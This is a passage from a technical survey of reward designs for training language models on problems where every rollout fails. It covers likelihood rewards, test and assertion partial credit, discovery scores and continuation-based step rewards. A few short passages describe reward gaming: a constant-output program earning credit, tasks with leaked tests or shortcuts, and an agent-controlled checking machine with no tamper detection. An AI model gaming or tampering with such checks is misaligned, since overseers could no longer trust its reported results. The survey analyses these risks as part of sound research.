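Another family of rewards measures how likely the model was to give the correct answer, regardless of the answer it sampled. The training program keeps the response's reasoning z, replaces its final answer with the reference answer a*, and runs the model once over the resulting text. The model assigns a probability to each token of the reference answer. Their product is π(a* | x, z), the probability that the model would write the reference answer after problem x and reasoning z. VeriFree, the method introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses this probability as the reward.

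The reward varies even when every sampled answer is wrong, because each answer is one draw from the model's probabilities. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08 in four rollouts. All four sampled answers have an 88% chance of being wrong, in which case the binary rewards are tied. The probabilities still differ, and GRPO would turn them into advantages of −0.69, −0.69, −0.34 and 1.72. Training would then reinforce the reasoning that made the correct answer most likely.

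If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the binary reward averaged over the final answers the model could sample after its reasoning. The last rollout earns 0.08 every time, instead of a reward of 1 in 8% of draws and 0 in the rest. Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected update stays the same and that its variance is no larger. VeriFree therefore replaces rare large updates with frequent small ones, but it doesn't speed up learning on average when the correct answer is extremely unlikely after any reasoning the model samples. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, their 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with a separate model checking the answers.

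Taking the logarithm of the probability preserves a signal at much lower values. If two responses give the correct answer probabilities of one in a million and one in 100,000, the probabilities differ by only 0.000009, but their natural logarithms differ by 2.3, the same as for 1% and 10%. GRPO's division would also enlarge the difference between the raw probabilities, unless that difference is smaller than the constant in the denominator. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm to get a finer signal than a binary check provides.

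*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms using RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For short, checkable mathematics answers, both did about as well as the binary reward or slightly better. For long answers such as proofs, the model learned nothing from the plain probability, because the chance of writing a long reference word for word is almost zero. The logarithm helped, but only about as much as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. The model learned to give those answers more probability without learning to work them out, and its reasoning became very short and stayed that way.

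Zhou and colleagues had warned that methods based on the logarithm usually also train the model to write the reference answer after whatever reasoning it produced. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the correct answer is 6, the model learns to write 6 anyway. VeriFree reduces this effect by weighting that part of the update by the probability of the correct answer, which is low after such reasoning.

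*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so that one unlikely token can't bring the reward close to zero. In the paper's example, raising the first of three token probabilities from 0.01 to 0.05, with the others fixed at 0.7 and 0.9, increases the product fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.032, but the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. The method also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, which removes credit for answers that were easy to guess. Averaging makes training steadier, but the reward no longer measures the chance of success. When the first probability is 0.01, the model would write the whole answer less than 1% of the time and still score 0.54, because the later tokens are easy to predict once the reference has supplied the first one.

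In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over seven benchmarks was 53.6 with the probability reward, 52.6 with a rule-based binary reward and 49.4 with VeriFree. Adding the probability reward to a binary one on mathematics problems raised the score on one benchmark from 44.8 to 48.8 but lowered it on another from 50.0 to 49.0. Yu and colleagues justify combining the two rewards by noting that 199 is generally a better answer than 1 when the correct answer is 200. But their reward doesn't measure how close the sampled answer is, because it discards that answer and depends only on the reasoning before it.

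They also checked the reward against human labels, and it separated correct responses from incorrect ones better than a trained verifier did. The check covered only problems with both correct and incorrect responses, so it doesn't show whether the reward can rank responses that are all wrong.

When every correctly formatted rollout in a group fails, *P2S* scores the steps of the failed responses. The model first receives the problem and its correct answer and writes several lines of reasoning that lead to that answer. The reference is the one that makes the correct answer most probable. Each step of a failed response then earns credit for how much the text so far raises the log-probability of some remaining part of the reference, compared with masking that text. The last step earns the log-probability of the correct answer, and later steps count for more than earlier ones.

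On DROP, Zhong and colleagues measured 70.7% accuracy with the step scores and 68.4% without them. These are averages over all test questions, so we can't tell from them whether the model solved problems it had always failed. The result also depended on the quality of the reference reasoning. When they chose it at random from the model's attempts, accuracy fell to 66.2%, below the run with no step scores. A model that can't solve a problem may also struggle to write sound reasoning towards an answer it has been given, and comparing its attempts with that flawed reasoning could do more harm than good.

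## Rewarding passed tests, completed subtasks and measured improvements

An automated checker can often run a failed response and measure how far it got. It can give a program test inputs, inspect the files an agent left behind, or time a piece of code. Unlike a comparison with reference text, this doesn't penalise a correct solution for looking unusual, but someone has to write checks that suit the problem.

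### Passed tests

Programming problems used for training usually come with a set of tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. The binary reward is 1 only if a program passes all of them. The simplest partial-credit reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes 15 of 20 earns 0.75.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, count only the tests that a program passes before its first failure. If a program passes k of n tests before failing one, their linear reward is k/n and their squared reward is (k/n)². If test 11 of 20 is the first to fail, k is 10, so the linear reward is 0.5 and the squared reward is 0.25. Later tests don't count, so these rewards can differ greatly from the fraction passed:

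| Program | Fraction passed | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only test 11 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fails only test 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails tests 16 to 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that lets a model learn from problems it can't yet solve. They square the score so that passing the early tests earns little reward, which discourages programs that pass only those.

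Squaring the reward changes the advantages in a GRPO update only if the group contains more than two different scores. Suppose each program runs through 20 tests until it fails one, and four programs pass 0, 5, 10 and 20. The program that passes 10 gets an advantage of 0.17 under the linear reward and −0.20 under the squared one, so squaring makes the update slightly discourage a half-correct program instead of slightly encouraging it.

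Fu and colleagues compared the rewards by training Qwen3-4B-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the same data with each one. The data were about 4,500 contest problems and 4,200 prompts that showed the model one of its own earlier attempts and asked for a better one. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in one attempt on two editions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems.

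| Training reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| Binary | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Linear | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| Squared | 70.40 | 61.57 |

The benchmarks count a problem as solved only if the program passes every test, so the higher scores mean that partial credit during training led to more full solutions. The binary reward barely helped. When the models could revise their programs over up to 16 attempts, the model trained with the binary reward scored 70.55% on v5, slightly below the untrained model's 71.29%, while the model trained with the squared reward scored 75.97%. The choice of reward also mattered more than the extra prompts. Without those prompts, the model trained with the squared reward still scored 66.95% and 57.96% in one attempt, higher than the model trained with both the binary reward and the extra prompts.

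It isn't clear which problems the gain came from. The model already solved more than half of the benchmark before this training, and Fu and colleagues don't report how many training problems it never solved. Partial credit also ranks failed programs in groups that contain a success, so the model may have learned mostly from problems it could sometimes solve.

### Completed subtasks

Similar checks exist for agents, which are models that work over many turns by running commands or calling tools. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. In one such task, the agent has to search hundreds of versions of a project for the one that introduced a defect, repair it and prove that the repair works. When the agent finishes, a script that it hasn't seen runs a list of assertions, each of which checks one requirement. If P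 assertions pass, the reward for the whole attempt is

r = P/20

Yang and colleagues found the binary reward too sparse because the model rarely completed the harder tasks. Each batch of attempts also took hundreds of hours of machine time, but the binary reward provided only one bit of information per attempt.

The divisor is 20 for every task, although the median task has 4 assertions and some have more than 30. Passing 10 of 20 assertions therefore earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, whereas dividing by each task's own number of assertions would give 0.5 for both. Yang and colleagues wanted passing ten assertions to earn more because it usually takes more work. Under GRPO, this choice would make almost no difference, since all rollouts in a group attempt the same task. But they used PPO with one rollout per task. PPO takes its baseline from a critic, the second network that predicts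 the reward, so tasks with more assertions can produce larger updates. Passing the last assertion adds 0.05, the same as any other, so there is no bonus for finishing a task.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks and gives no partial credit, a run with binary rewards raised the success rate from 43.8% to 47.2%. The run with the assertion count raised it from 49.4% to 64.0%, but started from a version of the model that had already been improved by fine-tuning. The runs also used different training tasks, and only the assertion-count run had a critic trained in advance and a technique that keeps the model's internal routing the same in sampling and training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of the reward.

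Most of the later run's gain came from tasks of medium difficulty, where success rose from 58% to 78%. Success on hard tasks rose only from 30% to 33%, although it rose from 28.3% to 38.0% on a separate set of 100 hard tasks. Some hard tasks may have been missing from training because the system cancelled the slowest attempts in each batch to save time, including 48 out of 561 in one measured step. A reward for partial progress can't help with attempts that never reach the checker.

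Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO with the same reward. Success was 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the PPO run had reached 56.2% after 10. They attribute this partly to groups in which every rollout failed. With this reward, though, the rollouts in such a group receive equal rewards only if they all pass the same number of assertions. That may be common when the median task has four assertions, but they don't report how often it happened.

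In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a voice agent for progress at each turn. They trained the 30-billion-parameter agent to handle customer-service calls, for example about flight bookings. It listens to a simulated caller and uses tools to read or change a database. The outcome reward is 1 only if the agent meets every condition of the task, such as leaving the database in the correct final state. They add 0.1 to this reward for each successful tool call and subtract 0.1 for each failed one.

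Fan and colleagues sample four conversations per task. If all four fail, their tool calls might still bring their total rewards to 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, from which GRPO would compute advantages of 1.18, −1.52, 0.51 and −0.17. Fan and colleagues instead compute an advantage for each turn from the rewards that follow it. The share of groups that produced a gradient, and so could change the model, rose from 16% with the outcome reward alone to 99.6%.

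Even random rewards would give nearly every group a gradient, so a gradient isn't necessarily useful. Better evidence comes from τ-Voice, a separately built test with different voices, telephone-quality sound and a different simulated caller. The agent's single-attempt success rate on this test rose from 24% to 53% after training, and from 4% to 24% in the telecom tasks, where it had been lowest. The test uses the same task scenarios as the training, so it mainly shows that the agent can cope with new callers and sound. Fan and colleagues give no success rate for an agent trained on the outcome alone, so we can't tell how much the tool-call reward contributed.

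A reward for each step can encourage an agent to prolong its conversations, but this agent's average number of turns on τ-Voice fell from 26 to 24. The share of tasks in which it got stuck repeating a failed action also fell, from 14% to 5%.

Rewarding tool calls has also produced poor results. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained text agents on airline tasks from the same family of benchmarks. They gave 1 point for a call that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for a call that only read data and 0.1 for any other call that changed data. After this training, a 30-billion-parameter model completed 54% of new tasks, down from 58%. The same model completed 68% when trained on the outcome alone.

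Among the 5,952 rollouts examined, read-only calls were as common in successful rollouts as in failed ones (50.1% and 50.0%), so rewarding them gave the model no information about success. The advantage calculation also discouraged look-ups that the agent needed, because a read-only call in a failed rollout typically got +0.05 from its own reward and −0.87 from the outcome. This can't happen in a group where every rollout fails, because the outcome then contributes zero.

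Modecrua and colleagues then set each reward according to how strongly that type of call correlated with success. Read-only calls received 0, and calls that changed the wrong data received −0.1. The model succeeded in 69.5% of 200 test conversations, only three more conversations than with the outcome reward alone. They also attribute about 70% of the original 14-point drop to a lower learning rate, so the experiment is weaker evidence against tool-call rewards than the drop suggests.

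The difference between speech and text may partly explain why the results differ. Fan and colleagues found that their untrained agent misheard a name, number or other value in 32% of spoken attempts, while the corresponding error rate in text was 2%. A misheard booking number makes a look-up fail, so a successful look-up in a spoken conversation is evidence that the agent understood the caller. In text, the agent can copy the number, so a successful look-up is weaker evidence of understanding. Modecrua and colleagues' method could detect such differences, but it needs some successful rollouts to compare with the failed ones.

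### Measured improvements on open problems

For some problems, a computer can score an attempt even though nobody knows the best solution. Paul Erdős posed one such problem in 1955. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that when each number in B is subtracted from each number in A, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the differences −2, −3, −1 and −2, so the most common difference occurs twice. A better split, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, gives −1, −2, 2 and 1, so each difference occurs only once.

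For large n, the smallest possible count is about c × n for some constant c. The exact value of c is unknown, but mathematicians have proved that it is above 0.379005. A suitable step function, which describes how densely A fills each part of the range, proves an upper bound on c. A program can check that the function meets the conditions and compute the bound. It can then compare two functions without a lower bound on the count, and each new record is a result in its own right. The upper bound alone doesn't show how much further improvement is possible.

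The same approach works for program speed. A checker confirms that a program gives the right output, then measures how long the program takes to run. The checker still needs a way to recognise correct output, but nobody has to know how to write a faster program.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use such scores to train a model on the one problem they want to solve. An open model with about 120 billion parameters generates 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, which costs about $500 per problem. The reward is the score itself when higher is better, and 1 divided by the score when lower is better, as with a running time or an upper bound. Invalid attempts earn zero.

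Their training objective differs from the usual one because a discovery needs one excellent attempt, not a good average. They maximise

J = log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β sets how strongly the objective concentrates on the best ones. Apart from a term that keeps the model close to its original version, the advantage of an attempt is exp(βR) divided by the average of exp(βR), minus 1. The table compares this with GRPO for a group of four attempts:

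| Reward | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage | −1.70 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Advantage under J, with β = 20 | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.53 | 2.47 |

The new objective encourages only the best of the three valid attempts, while GRPO encourages all three. The method adjusts β for each starting point because too large a value makes early training unstable and too small a value leaves little signal once improvements become small.

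The method also starts new attempts from a collection of past solutions, favouring those that rank highly or have already led to good results. It adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely tried, so that the attempts don't all start from the same few early solutions.

The next table compares the results with the best earlier ones and with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without training. The two autocorrelation problems concern how a function overlaps with shifted copies of its mirror image. TriMul is a matrix operation used to predict protein structures, timed here on an Nvidia H100 chip. The AtCoder contests score programs for scheduling and geometry problems. The last problem is to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

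| Problem | Better if | Best earlier result | Best untrained attempt | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap constant | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation bound | lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul, microseconds | lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder geometry contest | higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
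| AtCoder scheduling contest | higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Gene-activity denoising | higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Training produced a record on every problem in the table except the second autocorrelation bound. It also matched the best known results for packing circles into a square, and did not significantly beat the best human entry in another chip-programming contest. The records differ in importance. Repeated sampling from the untrained model was enough to beat the earlier bound on the Erdős problem. For denoising, Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed the work, warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insight.

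TriMul is the clearest case of training reaching something the model didn't otherwise produce. None of the 25,600 untrained attempts came close to the best human program. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on this problem, using their own timing system:

| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| J, with adjusted β | yes | 1,203 |
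| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| J, with adjusted β | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| No training | no | 5,352 |

Ordinary training on the measured time, with each attempt starting from scratch, did little better than no training. Building on earlier solutions brought most of the improvement, but only combining it with the new objective beat the human record of 1,371. These are single runs, and more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

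Later work has studied how to turn the measured score into a reward. Near a record, the raw differences are tiny. For example, lowering the Erdős bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876 raises its reciprocal only from 2.62520 to 2.62553. *CURIO* (2026) uses the score or its reciprocal for six of its seven discovery problems. For the seventh, a third autocorrelation bound, it rescales the score and cubes it, so that the same improvement raises the reward more for a good solution than for a poor one.

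*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared several rewards on three tasks, with results scaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result. A reward of 1 for any improvement on the baseline led to an average result of 0.210. A reward with several levels and a fixed threshold for the top level reached 0.294. A similar reward reached 1.033 when the threshold moved with the 70th percentile of the scores. The moving threshold probably did better because a fixed one stops distinguishing between attempts once nearly all of them pass it.

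### When passing more checks means being closer to a solution

A set of 20 tests gives useful partial credit only if programs can pass some without passing the others. If every test depends on one function that crashes, all 20 fail until the model fixes it and then all 20 pass, so the reward is nearly binary. Overlapping tests can also give too much credit for one ability. If 18 of the 20 tests use small inputs, a program that tries every possibility may score 0.9 but be far too slow for the other two.

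Yang and colleagues tried to make each assertion represent a similar amount of work, which they say holds only approximately. They also used a language model to reject tasks with leaked tests, shortcuts, hidden requirements or checks too weak to confirm the goal. After 70 steps, a model trained on the filtered tasks scored 61.8% on Terminal-Bench and one trained on a larger unfiltered set scored 59.9%, a difference of about two tasks. Even with filtering, the checks aren't fully independent of the agent, because the checking script runs on a machine the agent controls and nothing there detects tampering.

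Some tests are so easy that a constant output passes them. Suppose a problem has the answer YES or NO and 10 of its 20 tests expect NO. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a program that always prints NO earns 0.5, while a serious attempt that crashes earns 0. Training would then push the model towards printing NO. Counting only the tests passed before the first failure greatly reduces the constant program's reward. If the tests are in random order, it earns an average of 0.045 under the linear reward and 0.006 under the squared one. Checks that every attempt passes do no harm under GRPO, since subtracting the group mean removes their credit.

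If such a count starts with the hardest test, every program that fails that test earns zero, even if it passes all the others. Easy tests should therefore come first.

For tasks with several stages, a model that has completed one stage must also have a reasonable chance of completing the next. Suppose a task has ten stages, and the model completes each stage it reaches 30% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts, but in a group of 16 rollouts, at least one would complete the first stage 99.7% of the time. Training can make that stage more reliable, which gives the model more chances to practise the next. But if the sixth stage succeeds only once in a million tries, the rollouts will eventually all stop after the fifth. They then earn the same reward, so training stalls as it would with a binary reward, but at a higher score.

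Even well-ordered tests may not measure how much work remains. On a problem that needs a fast algorithm, a slow program might pass the first 14 of 20 tests but need a complete rewrite to pass the rest. A program with the right algorithm might fail all 20 because of one wrong index, which a single change would fix. Every reward based on passed tests ranks the slow program higher.

In T1's training, the average reward and the number of solved tasks also rose at different times. The reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then stayed between 0.34 and 0.36. Success on Terminal-Bench stayed between 55% and 57% from step 20 to step 60, then rose to 64% by step 110. The benchmark tasks differ from the training tasks, so the two measures needn't match exactly, but the average number of passed assertions was a poor predictor of when the agent would complete more tasks.

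On the first autocorrelation problem, small improvements did lead to better methods. The model lowered the bound to about 1.510 by refining a standard optimisation method, and then to 1.504 mostly by switching to linear programming, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints. It set the record after it began to focus on the constraints closest to being violated. At each stage, it could start from valid solutions and try to improve them. Problems whose attempts are simply right or wrong have no such intermediate results, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method can't yet be applied to them.

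## Scoring steps by sampling continuations

We can score a partial solution by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. This works even when a finished attempt can only be marked right or wrong. It requires a known final answer, but not a reference solution, tests for individual parts, or human scores for the steps.

### The value of a partial solution

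The training program first cuts a response into steps, for example at line breaks. After each step, it gives the model the problem and the text so far, and the model writes several new endings, called continuations. If c of K continuations reach the correct answer, the estimated value of the partial solution s is

V̂(s) = c/K

The score for a step from s to s′ is the change in value, V̂(s′) − V̂(s). The value of a finished response is its reward, 0 or 1, so no continuations are needed to estimate it.

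Suppose a model attempts the earlier problem about the 900 residents, and the program samples eight continuations from each point:

| Latest step | Correct continuations | Value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (problem only) | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | |
| Notes that 705 residents own no diamond ring | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Writes the correct equation | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.625 |
| Adds the four totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
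| Answers 40 | finished | 0 | −0.125 |

The binary reward marks the whole response as a failure. The step credits are positive for the equation, negative for the faulty addition and zero for the irrelevant remark. One continuation still succeeds after the mistake because the wrong total gives a fractional number of residents, which can prompt the model to check its work.

Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2023) used continuations to label steps automatically, then trained a step verifier to predict the labels. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that such methods score a step by the value after it rather than the change in value. In the example, any idle remark right after the equation would score 0.75. They add that automatically labelled step rewards had until then improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

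*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) rewards each step by the change in V̂ and samples the continuations during training, so V̂ always reflects the current model. It keeps the PPO algorithm but replaces the critic's predictions with V̂, because the critic barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Every token in a step gets the same credit, and the continuations are used only to estimate values.

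With models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, VinePPO achieved higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. It matched their best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Most steps hardly changed the chance of success, so rewarding all steps equally gives much of the credit to text that made little difference.

A value based on a few continuations is a rough estimate. If a step leaves the true chance of success at 50%, four continuations sampled before it and four sampled after it will contain different numbers of successes 73% of the time, so a useless step usually gets some credit, positive or negative. These errors average out over many samples. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that feeding text back to a model may not exactly restore the state in which it wrote the text, so the average is right only for continuations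 sampled by feeding the text back.

### Why some continuations must succeed

If a partial solution leads to a correct answer 1% of the time, four continuations sampled from it will all fail 96% of the time, giving it an estimated value of zero. Suppose a good step raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and four continuations are sampled before the step and four after it. All eight fail 96% of the time, and the step gets no credit. In most of the other cases it gets 0.25, about 28 times its true value of 0.009. The credit is correct on average, but the model rarely receives any. A 95% chance of seeing even one success after the step would require about 300 continuations from that point.

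Continuations can still distinguish between rollouts when all of them fail. On a problem with a 1% success rate, eight rollouts include a correct one only 8% of the time. Sampling 20 continuations for each rollout brings the total to 168 attempts and raises the chance of at least one success to up to 82%. A successful continuation identifies a partial solution that can lead to a correct answer, even if the original response went wrong later.

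This works mainly because there are more attempts. Since the model wrote the partial solutions itself, its continuations succeed on average exactly as often as new attempts do. Some start from promising points and others from hopeless ones, but these balance out. If the success rate is one in a million, there is a 99.98% chance that all 168 attempts fail and every step in the group earns zero.

### Letting another model finish the solution

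Setlur and colleagues take the continuations from a second model, which they call the prover. A step earns credit if it makes the prover more likely to succeed. If p(s) is the chance that the model in training succeeds from s, and q(s) is the prover's chance, the step's total credit is

p(s′) + α[q(s′) − q(s)]

where α sets the weight of the prover's progress. On an unsolved problem, p is close to zero, so nearly all the credit comes from the prover. Each step is credited only with its own effect on q, so the credit doesn't cancel over the response.

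No step earns credit if the prover is too weak or too strong, because q barely changes from step to step. It stays near zero when the prover fails from every point, and near one when the prover succeeds from every point, including the bare problem. Using the model being trained as its own prover also adds nothing on average, because the outcome reward already favours steps that raise the model's chance of success.

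One way to get a prover of medium strength is to give the model K tries at finishing and count the result as a success if any try is correct. This raises the chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the credit that two helpful steps would then earn:

| Tries (K) | Step raises p from 2% to 10% | Step raises p from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
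| 32 | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| 256 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

The best number of tries, K, depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If the chance of success, p, is zero both before and after a step, the step gets zero credit for every K. Extra tries can therefore raise a small chance of success, but they can't replace a prover with abilities the model lacks.

Setlur and colleagues used an artificial task to test how prover strength affects training. The model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens somewhere in its output. With a prover of suitable strength, the model reached 100% accuracy within 350 training iterations, while the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave almost no credit on most steps. When they used provers to guide a search for solutions to MATH problems, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did better with a four-try prover than with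 a two-try or 32-try one.

A prover's usefulness depends on more than its strength. The paper's analysis shows that a good prover must distinguish between the steps the model actually writes, and its ranking of them must not differ much from how useful they are to the model. A weaker prover can meet both conditions. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter model.

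For those runs they trained a step verifier to predict the prover's progress, so they didn't have to sample continuations during reinforcement learning. On MATH, the resulting models were over 7 points more accurate than models trained on outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth of the training samples to match their accuracy. The reduction in total computing is smaller, because producing the verifier's training data requires many continuations.

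Combined with a step-by-step search, the progress-trained model also solved problems in 16 or 32 attempts that the starting model had failed in 256. It solved substantially more of these problems than the outcome-trained model did. This is encouraging, but 256 failures don't rule out a small initial success rate, and the search contributed to the result as well as the training.

### Learning step rewards from final outcomes

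Sampling continuations is expensive, so some methods instead learn from finished attempts which steps tend to occur in successful ones. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a separate reward model for this purpose. The reward model is itself a language model and learns from responses labelled only as right or wrong. Each token then earns

log[reward model's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token]

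The reference model is a fixed copy from before training. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is about −0.69. The token rewards add up to the log-ratio for the whole response, and training pushes this log-ratio higher for correct responses than for wrong ones.

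On a problem that the model has never solved, all the labels are the same. Any preference among the failed responses must therefore come from what the reward model learned on other problems, which may not apply to this one.

The separate reward model seems important. Singh and colleagues tried a simpler ratio that used the model being trained in place of the reward model. They measured how well the resulting differences in reward between steps aligned with a direction that would raise accuracy. On a scale from −1 to 1, the alignment was −0.01, no better than for randomly shuffled step rewards, while a reward based on continuations scored 0.84. They didn't test PRIME itself this way.

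Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compare successful and failed attempts more directly. Let w⁺(s, a) be how often action a in state s occurs in recorded successes, and w⁻(s, a) how often it occurs in recorded failures. The reward for the action is

outcome reward + λ × clip(log[w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)])

where λ is a weight and the clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β. An action that occurs in 30% of successes and 10% of failures earns log 3 = 1.10 before weighting. In practice, exact states rarely recur, so a classifier learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones and supplies the ratio. The researchers keep adding new attempts to both sets during training.

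They prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is true of writing text. The proof works because an action that once led to success can do so again.

The method needs a recorded success before it can start. Until then, w⁺ is zero everywhere, so the logarithm is minus infinity and the clip turns it into −β for every action. Failed attempts of equal length then receive equal rewards. If their lengths differ, the constant penalty favours the shorter ones, regardless of progress.

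The robot experiments fit this account. In one test, the researchers trained a robot policy from scratch, starting at 0% success, but they first supplied 200 successful demonstrations. The method learned the tasks, and so did an older method that used the demonstrations and ignored the outcome reward. In another test, a pretrained policy already succeeded in 10–30% of attempts, and the new reward brought it to 90% in about half as many steps as the outcome reward alone required. Tsao and colleagues leave language models to future work.

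### The step reward already inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO gives separate credit to steps whenever rollouts in a group begin with the same text, although it appears not to. The proof assumes that the algorithm makes one update per batch and averages the loss over all tokens in the group.

Suppose three of four rollouts share their first step and then diverge. One of these three succeeds, and the other two fail, as does the fourth rollout. The successful rollout has an advantage of 1.73, and each failed one has −0.58. The shared step's total weight in the update is therefore 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.58 (before rounding), or 0.19 for each of the three rollouts that contain it.

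We get the same number by treating the three rollouts as continuations of the shared step. One of the three succeeds, so the step's value is 0.33. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives 0.19. In general, GRPO's update is the same as one that rewards each token with the average outcome of all rollouts that share the text up to and including that token.

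Rollouts in the same group often share an opening. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six rollouts, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening. But a shared opening can be as short as one token, so this count doesn't show that rollouts often share whole steps of reasoning. The overlap grew during training as the model's responses became more alike.

When every rollout in a group fails, every average outcome is zero, so the implicit reward for every step is also zero, however much text the rollouts share. The theorem restates the usual update without adding information to it.

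When a group has mixed results, GRPO can make the opening of the best rollout less likely if several poor rollouts share it. Sullivan and Koller correct this flaw by dividing each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. The correction raised average accuracy on five benchmarks in three of four comparisons, but it can't help with groups in which every rollout failed.

### What the continuations cost

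Most comparisons of step rewards give each method the same number of training updates, although an update that samples continuations takes far more compute than one that doesn't. Singh and colleagues instead gave each method the same amount of compute, in a study of 1,668 runs on six models. They tested step rewards on four of the models, all from the Qwen family, and used the other two only to study the choice of training problems.

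They compute their main step reward by cutting each response at five evenly spaced points and sampling four continuations from each cut. The text remaining after the five cuts is 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of a response, which adds up to 2.5 responses. Four continuations per cut therefore take about as many tokens as ten full responses, so about 10/11 (91%) of all generated tokens are in continuations that the program scores and discards.

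With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, this reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But with the same number of generated tokens, GRPO made 584 updates while the step reward made only 50 and ended 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, the step reward was 7.8 points behind. This gap is smaller because a computer can generate many continuations at once and doesn't have to train on them. Only the comparison at equal tokens was part of the plan that the researchers had fixed in advance.

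They repeated the experiment with twelve new random seeds and fewer continuations. The last three columns show the difference from ordinary GRPO in percentage points:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | At equal updates | At equal tokens | At equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

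One continuation per cut works about as well per update as four, because the randomness of the continuations accounts for only 4% of the average squared size of the four-continuation update. But even the version that uses the least compute falls behind when methods are compared at equal tokens or equal time. Its advantage at equal updates also depends on the training set-up. In a separate experiment with a higher learning rate, the step reward changed accuracy by at most 3 points at a low weight and lowered it by 12.4 points at a high weight.

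Part of the loss in the main experiment came from a short length limit. It cut off 73% of the model's initial responses, so models that made more updates also had more chances to learn to finish in time. When the limit was doubled and each version trained for as long as ordinary GRPO, none scored higher than GRPO. The four-continuation reward was 3.3 points behind, and a version modelled on VinePPO was 1.1 points behind. The one-continuation reward was also 1.1 points behind, but that difference could be due to chance.

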